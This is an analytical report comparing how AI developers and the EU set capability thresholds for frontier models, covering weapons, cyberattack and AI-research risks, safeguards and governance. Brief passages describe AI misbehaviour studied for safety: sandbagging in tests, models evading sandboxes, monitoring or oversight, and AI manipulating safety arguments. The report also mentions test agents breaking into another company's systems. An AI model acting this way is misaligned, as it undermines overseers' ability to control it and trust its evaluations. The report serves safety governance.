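# Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI: How Developers and the EU Set, Test and Change Them

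## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says an AI model needs stronger safeguards. The ability might be coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing the research that goes into the next AI model. Developers set thresholds for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and protection against model theft.

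The companies that build frontier models mostly set these thresholds themselves. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built its policy around tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI has two categories, High and Critical. The European Union's AI Act starts instead from the amount of computation used to train the model.

### The if-then commitment

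A threshold has an effect only as the first half of an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an early primer on the idea, adds that if Y isn't ready in time, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it further, which can cost the company money. So a working commitment needs a specified ability, a test that can detect it, and a matching safeguard. The primer works through one example, for chemical and biological weapons, in enough detail to show where the difficulties are.

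The worry behind the example is that some of these weapons are fairly cheap to make for someone who knows how. Few people know how, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would supply the missing knowledge to anyone with access. The ability to watch for is therefore advising a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Notes to the primer describe this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. They give anything above 10% as an example of a substantial chance. They don't set how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offer Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

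Ideally, researchers would test this by recruiting people like that, giving half of them the model and half only a search engine and textbooks, and seeing who manages to build and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory could run a safer version with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model over a chat channel, find out where novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. In 2024, most testers simply asked models questions about biology and chemistry.

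Passing a quiz like that is much easier than guiding a novice through a weapons project, so a model that fails it almost certainly can't provide that guidance. A model that passes might or might not be dangerous. This uncertainty didn't matter while models failed. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer support the argument that the risk was low, though they didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. The company added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

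The primer handles this kind of uncertainty with a buffer: the developer acts when tests suggest the model is close to having the ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing training once the warning signs appear.

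One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces this threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the matching tier of safeguards, ASL-3, for the relevant models. The most visible part was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen what users send to the model and what it sends back, and block dangerous content. Anthropic's stated practice has been to apply the safeguards when a model has clearly come close to a threshold, even if it is unclear whether the model has passed it.

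### Why developers tie safeguards to ability

Tying safeguards to a capability instead of a date lets people agree on a promise even though nobody knows the right date and people who work on AI disagree about it by decades. Someone who expects the weapons-adviser ability next year can accept the same promise as someone who expects it never to arrive, because until it does, the promise requires little more than running some tests. The Carnegie Endowment counts this as one of the main attractions of the approach, along with the fact that it leaves weaker models alone. It also helps a company plan. If the security team expects the ability in two years, it knows what it has to build by then. However, a capability threshold is harder to administer than a date. Everyone can tell whether 1 January has arrived, whereas Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had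 anticipated.

Tying safeguards to a model's name would also fail. Developers choose names for marketing, and a model can do more under the same name once someone gives it better prompts, connects it to tools or trains it further on a narrow task. Developers therefore have to keep testing. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every three months of such further training, and set its warning tests to trigger early enough to allow for capability gains between rounds.

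This approach suits a small number of sudden catastrophes that someone could prevent. It works poorly for harm that builds up through many small incidents, where the Carnegie Endowment recommends noticing and reacting rather than committing in advance. It also requires a developer to guess today which abilities will matter later.

### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

Two other kinds of threshold are easy to confuse with a capability threshold. One is a compute threshold, which is set at an amount of computation used in training. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test. However, compute is only a proxy for capability. More compute tends to produce a more capable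 model, but so do better data and better algorithms, and the total doesn't show whether a model can answer questions about virology.

Companies mostly use compute to decide when to test a model, then choose their response based on its capabilities. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better algorithms. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires a screening test for any model the company has retrained with more than a third of the compute used for the original. Microsoft decides on safeguards only after assessing the model's capabilities in more detail.

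A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is a limit on expected harm, meaning likelihood times severity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 2 in 10,000. That is 20 expected deaths a year, so a regulator with a limit of 10 would forbid the model. Now suppose the companies that sell synthetic DNA start screening their orders carefully, and the added chance falls to 0.5 in 10,000. Expected deaths fall to 5 a year, and the regulator would allow the model even though its abilities haven't changed.

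Risk is hard to use directly as a threshold, even though it is what people care about, mainly because nobody has good numbers for likelihood. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that METR excerpts, defines catastrophic risk partly by severity, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It gives no figure for likelihood, only the words "foreseeable and material". A capability threshold replaces the likelihood estimate with a question that testers can at least try to answer, but it leaves out the rest of the world, including how well everyone else has prepared.

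Some schemes fall in between. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the scenarios that could produce them. Meta then asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of them across the ways people might plausibly use it. It calls the resulting cutoffs risk thresholds. Unlike a pure capability threshold, they depend on the setting as well as the model, though they don't involve multiplying anything.

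### Model weights and RAND's security levels

Half of the safeguards in the weapons example concern theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. Refusals and filters protect the public only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and, with a little further training, remove the refusals. Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone do this, so they can't rely on those safeguards afterwards.

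How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to steal them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and each level stands for the attackers a developer could probably hold off:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders at the company.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states.
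- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

Google DeepMind based the security levels in its first framework roughly on the upper part of this scale. At the top, almost no one could access the weights. When Anthropic explained in 2026 why it couldn't promise everything its earlier policy had implied, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest level, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

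### Where the policies came from and who has one

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they would stay below them. If they could not stay below them, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They were to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments were for risk thresholds, but most of the companies that published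 frameworks used capability thresholds. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and brought the first binding rules.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR, which looked for nine elements in each.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
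| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability in tests) | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

The three policies without capability thresholds belong to Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six Seoul signatories had published no framework, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

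These counts record whether an element is present, regardless of how strong it is. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) graded the policies on quality, with much less favorable results. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score only 51%, which is almost triple the median. The policies also change quickly. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 when METR made its comparison, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

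Outside the three best-known developers, the schemes vary a good deal. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the second version of the company's scheme, which adds loss of control to its earlier concerns with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and covers both models with public weights and closed ones. Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities, has defined levels from low to critical for three of them, and promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Amazon has one critical threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and will not release a model that passes any of them without appropriate safeguards.

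xAI, the maker of Grok, used to be the most numerical of the group. Its 2025 policy allowed release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. METR counts this as a capability threshold, which is generous, since the figure measures how often the model refuses and not what it knows. In December xAI (2025) was still advertising "quantitative thresholds". The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no such figures: xAI (2026) undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

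## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide what a threshold triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make if-then commitments but differ on what a threshold triggers, who decides whether the response is good enough, and whether work ever has to stop. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more than a year older than either, and the company's practice has since changed in several respects.

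### Anthropic's three columns

Anthropic based the structure of its first policy, in 2023, on biosafety levels, the graded rules laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. An AI Safety Level (ASL) meant both a tier of models and the safeguards those models needed. Anthropic stopped using the term for tiers of models in October 2024. Version 3.4 uses it only for safeguards already in place, such as the ASL-3 protections Anthropic switched on in 2025. The policy doesn't list ASL-4 controls for future models, because Anthropic came to think that specifying controls so far ahead was "overly rigid".

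Instead of a ladder, the policy now has a table with three columns. The left column holds four thresholds:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.
- AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
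- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

The middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold. The right column lists its recommendations for the whole industry, each written as an argument that a developer should be able to make.

For known weapons, Anthropic's plan nearly matches its recommendation. It recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include the classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. The company expects this to satisfy its recommendation, but it won't guarantee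 as much against attackers who keep adapting.

For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still fall short of what it recommends. The recommended protections would make even a well-funded team unlikely to steal the model or reliably jailbreak it, meaning trick it out of its safeguards. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at around RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against leading intelligence services. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to send policymakers advice on detecting threats from such weapons early. ASL-3 security, the minimum under this plan, does not cover sophisticated insiders.

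Under the even stricter recommendation for automated AI research, a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do experimental research on security, keep complete logs of critical development work and use AI systems to search them for signs of trouble, test Claude's behavior systematically, and have an internal team find more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do.

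Anthropic explains the split between the columns as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It will therefore promise only what it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do, and will campaign for the rest. Anthropic describes the problem fairly, but its approach means that it hasn't promised to meet the most demanding standards in the document.

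The middle column summarizes commitments made elsewhere, which vary in strength. Many come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" and that it will openly grade itself against them. It can change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it is failing to reach it. The pressure to meet them comes mostly from the prospect of reporting a failure in public, to employees as well as outsiders. Anthropic believes such pressure worked under its earlier policies, because safety work needs help from many teams with their own commercial deadlines.

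The other main source is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models, plus any internal model that could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. For each threat, Anthropic sets out its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It states whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommendation in the right column. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

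Risk Reports follow a schedule, so a model can come out between them. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic then reviews whether the decision to use that internal model still seems reasonable.

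Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already impose, the board and the Trust must approve the report rather than just be informed afterwards. If Anthropic also judges that the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

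The policy requires Anthropic to delay work in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither condition is met in a close race where even one rival at that level can't make that argument. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

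### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI decides which dangers deserve a threshold before it decides what the threshold triggers. Its framework deals only with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An area of capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
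- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale just described.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

Three areas meet all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for them before each release that the framework covers. Political persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, and OpenAI deals with it through its usage rules.

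Under the second criterion, a danger that nobody knows how to measure well can't have a threshold, however bad it might be. OpenAI puts such dangers on a second list, the Research Categories, and promises to work on threat models and tests for them. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI can't fully study it. It also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, because OpenAI considers the threat models for this too immature.

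Some Research Categories also affect what happens at a threshold. If a model reaches High capability in cyberattack and can also carry out long operations without human direction, OpenAI expects to require a separate report on misalignment, the danger that the model causes harm without any malicious user. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a way around the behavior or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

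OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each Tracked Category. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model with Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

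This division between release and development has exceptions. High capability in cyberattack also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A model that can break into well-defended systems might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. High capability in self-improvement triggers only security controls.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score in advance for each one. A model that reaches that score may have crossed the threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out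 each way the harm could occur, what OpenAI has done to prevent it, how well that works and how much risk is left. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

OpenAI's framework has the bluntest instruction of the three documents for Critical capability. In all three Tracked Categories, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had specified none, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, lists this omission as one of its concerns and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

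On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cyberattack capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks because of the evidence about Astra and an incident in which AI agents under test had broken into another company's systems. Smaller-scale work continued, but the largest planned training run was on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

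*Path to Astra* describes measures against the two dangers it says the safeguards had to cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It doesn't set a general standard for the next Critical model to meet. OpenAI got past the prohibition by making a case for one model and judging that case itself, although the rule had seemed to set out in advance how the prohibition could be lifted. The rule may still have done some good, since it caused costly delays, but a reader of the 2025 framework couldn't have predicted what would end them.

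OpenAI has since said that it will change the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, already sets out protections by stage. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse at release. Astra also had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The 2025 framework contains no requirement this specific for the period before internal use.

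In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's rules and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. One difference, OpenAI explains in the newer document, is that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on any legal compute threshold.

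### Google DeepMind's early warnings and safety cases

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities the model would need for each. It calls that minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). There are five CCLs, one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and two for different levels of AI research capability. Google DeepMind describes the manipulation CCL as exploratory.

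Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a CCL. For each CCL, it sets an alert threshold some way below that level, to allow for gains between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards, but if the model turns out to be far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test was too easy, but it also means that an alert alone doesn't oblige the company to add any protection.

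Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It fully assesses later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable and the difference could undermine the reasons for thinking the earlier version safe enough. To judge how much a model can speed up AI research, the company also looks at how fast its own research is progressing. It reasons that tests for misuse have to be conservative because terrorists or hackers might try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. But nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research, so the company considers its own progress good evidence of what the model can do.

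Once a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind requires a safety case before releasing it, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The company considers how well the safeguards stand up to attack, how widely it will offer the model and how often people have attempted the relevant kind of misuse. For misuse risks, it also considers what other companies' public models can already do. The framework then requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable.

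For weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, this approval is required only before external release, because Google DeepMind believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. For the AI research levels, approval is also required before high-risk internal use, since a model doing research inside the company could cause serious harm without being released. In both cases, further development can continue without a safety case, but it requires adequate security for the weights.

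Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for threats less serious than those its CCLs cover. Google DeepMind (2025) had previously refined its CCLs to identify the threats that needed its most rigorous governance, which left no formal step for lesser ones. There are TCLs in two areas. The first covers models that create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. The second covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its own circumstances, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A TCL requires safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but no safety case.

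The same version introduced Security Level 2+, which Google DeepMind recommends for models that reach a CCL for weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. It adds protection against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state to RAND's SL2. The extra measures might include identity checks for staff with sensitive access, searches of training data for tampering, and a 24-hour response team. For weapons, the company reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model couldn't carry out a very sophisticated theft. For cyberattack, it accepts that states might want the weights, but argues that defenders can adapt and that tighter security would hold back innovation too much. The company recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate AI research.

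These levels are weaker than they look in the framework's tables. Google DeepMind presents them as a minimum for the whole field and says they will do little good unless other developers adopt them too. It can accept lower security for its own models if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. In this respect, the levels resemble the right-hand column of Anthropic's table.

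*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomed both additions but called the new section on governance thin. The section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the people or committee who accept a risk on Google's behalf. The Russian-language article *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which draws on reporting by Quartz, described a plan to move 90 risk-assessment specialists from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division in charge of lobbying and public policy. Their work includes testing models for weapons risks, and several of them worried about losing independence and access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said that its work and access would stay the same. The framework doesn't explain such a team's role in the final decision, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the move matters.

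### A list of controls or an argument

A company can attach two kinds of requirement to a threshold. One is a list of specific controls, such as installing certain classifiers or reaching a certain level of security. The other is an obligation to argue, with evidence, that the risk is low, by whatever means the company chooses.

An outsider can check whether a company has met the requirements on a list, and a company under commercial pressure will find it awkward to pretend that a missing control exists. But someone has to write the list before anyone has seen the model. Anthropic's early policy fixed how much computation its testers should use for elicitation and how often they should run a full round of tests. A year later Anthropic loosened both rules, because it had found that specific methods went out of date and that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests.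 It had also planned to tighten safeguards automatically once a model could copy itself and survive independently, but then decided that this ability, at the level it had in mind, didn't call for tighter safeguards.

A company that argues its safeguards are adequate, instead of following a fixed list, can fit them to the situation. A trial with a few vetted users may be safe with protections that would be too weak for a public release, and several imperfect safeguards together may achieve what no single item on a list would. But at all three companies, the company itself makes the final judgment on whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective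 analysis. It aims for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", which is reasonable but gives outsiders very little to check.

Safety cases are also newer in AI than in the industries that invented them. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" in guidelines on training issued on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI said it was hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. A worse problem, raised in Anthropic's table, is that by the time AI can automate research, AI systems may be producing much of the analysis behind the safety argument and may be able to manipulate it.

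Even an honest and thorough argument can be hard for outsiders to use. Google published a 217-page safety report with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and in its summary of the frontier assessment it couldn't rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, praised the report's length but often could not work out what its scores meant. With a list of controls, readers would at least know what to look for.

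All three companies use both methods, leaning towards lists of safeguards when the danger is theft and towards arguments when it is misuse. This makes sense because the weights need guarding against much the same thieves however the company offers the model, whereas the right misuse safeguards depend on who is using it and for what. Anthropic also keeps ASL-3 as a minimum alongside its argument about known weapons. OpenAI publishes examples of safeguards but warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

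A minimum list of controls combined with a safety argument seems the best of these arrangements. Outsiders can check the list, and the argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw when the list was written. Unfortunately, the minimum requirements are firmest for dangers that the companies already know how to handle. None of the three frameworks contains a detailed list of required controls for a model that can automate AI research.

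Arguments about risk also make it easier for a company to excuse itself by citing its rivals, because they can always include the point that a similar model is already available with weaker safeguards. Whether a control is in place doesn't depend on what other companies do. All three frameworks allow this point in some form. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust if the point plays a major role, while Google DeepMind lists it among the ordinary factors in its assessment. If two companies each used Google DeepMind's clause on security, they could justify weak protection by citing each other.

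OpenAI's version guards against that. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. If every company followed that last condition, they couldn't all weaken their safeguards together.

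The three companies' rules differ most on a model that could do the work of a company's own AI researchers. OpenAI would have to stop developing such a model until it had specified a Critical standard. Google DeepMind could continue development, but would need a safety case before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use internally. Anthropic would report on the model, and would have to delay only if the company had a clear lead or if all its competitors at that level could show strong safeguards. OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, although its handling of Astra suggests the stop might be short.

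Outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic must obtain it when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also demand a review at any time. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require such assessments. Google DeepMind involves outsiders when it considers that appropriate.

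| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a threshold trigger? | The company's planned safeguards for that threshold, and an assessment in the next Risk Report | High: safeguards and security controls. Critical: the same to a higher standard, which the framework leaves undefined | CCL: safeguards, a safety case and a recommended security level. TCL: safeguards and a risk assessment |
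| Does it bind before internal use, or only before release? | No general gate before internal use; analysis of a much riskier internal model is due within 30 days of that finding | High: before release, with security controls during development; for cyberattack, also before large-scale internal use. Critical: during development | Misuse: before external release. AI research and stealth: also before high-risk internal use. Security applies during development |
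| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with oversight by a board committee | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Must work ever halt? | Yes, in two situations that depend on competitors, and only for models past the automated-research threshold | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified a standard for safeguards and security | No explicit halt; release waits until the company finds the risk acceptable |
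| Must outsiders review? | Yes, if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or if the Trust asks | No; at OpenAI's discretion | No; at Google DeepMind's discretion |

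## Wording a threshold for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and sabotage

Each of these rules starts with a sentence or two describing a dangerous ability, and a few words in that description can decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. For misuse, the description specifies who the model helps, what they could do without it, what they can do with it, and how much damage could result. A threshold is strict if a fairly weak model would cross it, and each of these four choices can make it stricter or laxer.

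Thresholds usually concern help given to novices or experts. Novices need guidance through almost every step, including those an expert would never think to write down, while experts need only the piece they are missing. Developers therefore tend to pair novices with known weapons and skilled teams with new ones. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. Such a threshold is fairly lax, because a model has to be very good before it adds much to what a state's own scientists can do. No weapons threshold now in force at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind names states as recipients of help.

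The baseline matters because a model's contribution depends on what people already had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of team has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the AI models already on the market, and a 5% chance with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as it was in 2021, but only a quarter more likely than it is with competing models. A developer that always compared its model with the latest competitors could release a long series of slightly more capable models without ever crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline prevents this. Its drawback is that it counts help people could now get elsewhere, and all three companies allow for that later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

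A threshold for helping to make a weapon is stricter than one for helping to make and release it, because the model's help might fall short at each added step. Lowering the level of damage also makes a threshold stricter, since some models could help with attacks that could kill thousands but not with attacks that could kill millions.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher threshold mainly for new ones. Google DeepMind instead has a CCL for severe harm and a TCL for harm that is significant but not severe.

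| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | To do what | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | "Serious potential" for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a new weapon | Comparable to Covid-19, or worse |
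| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known threat | No separate figure; the framework as a whole covers harm to thousands |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle alone | Potentially millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out "reference scenarios" | "Severe", with no figure |
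| Google DeepMind, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out "reference scenarios" | Significant but not severe |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe almost the same novice, but Anthropic's must be able to create and deploy the threat, while OpenAI's only has to create it, so OpenAI's threshold is stricter if read literally. OpenAI also uses a baseline of 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly help" means more help than a textbook or than last year's chatbots.

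Neither company specifies how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or to one that enables all of them. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, the Carnegie Endowment's primer, was more specific and suggested a better than 10% chance of success for a certain kind of person.

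OpenAI uses one pair of levels for both biological and chemical weapons. It prioritizes biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is sensible as long as models improve at biology and chemistry together, but OpenAI could fail to detect a model that was unusually good at chemistry alone.

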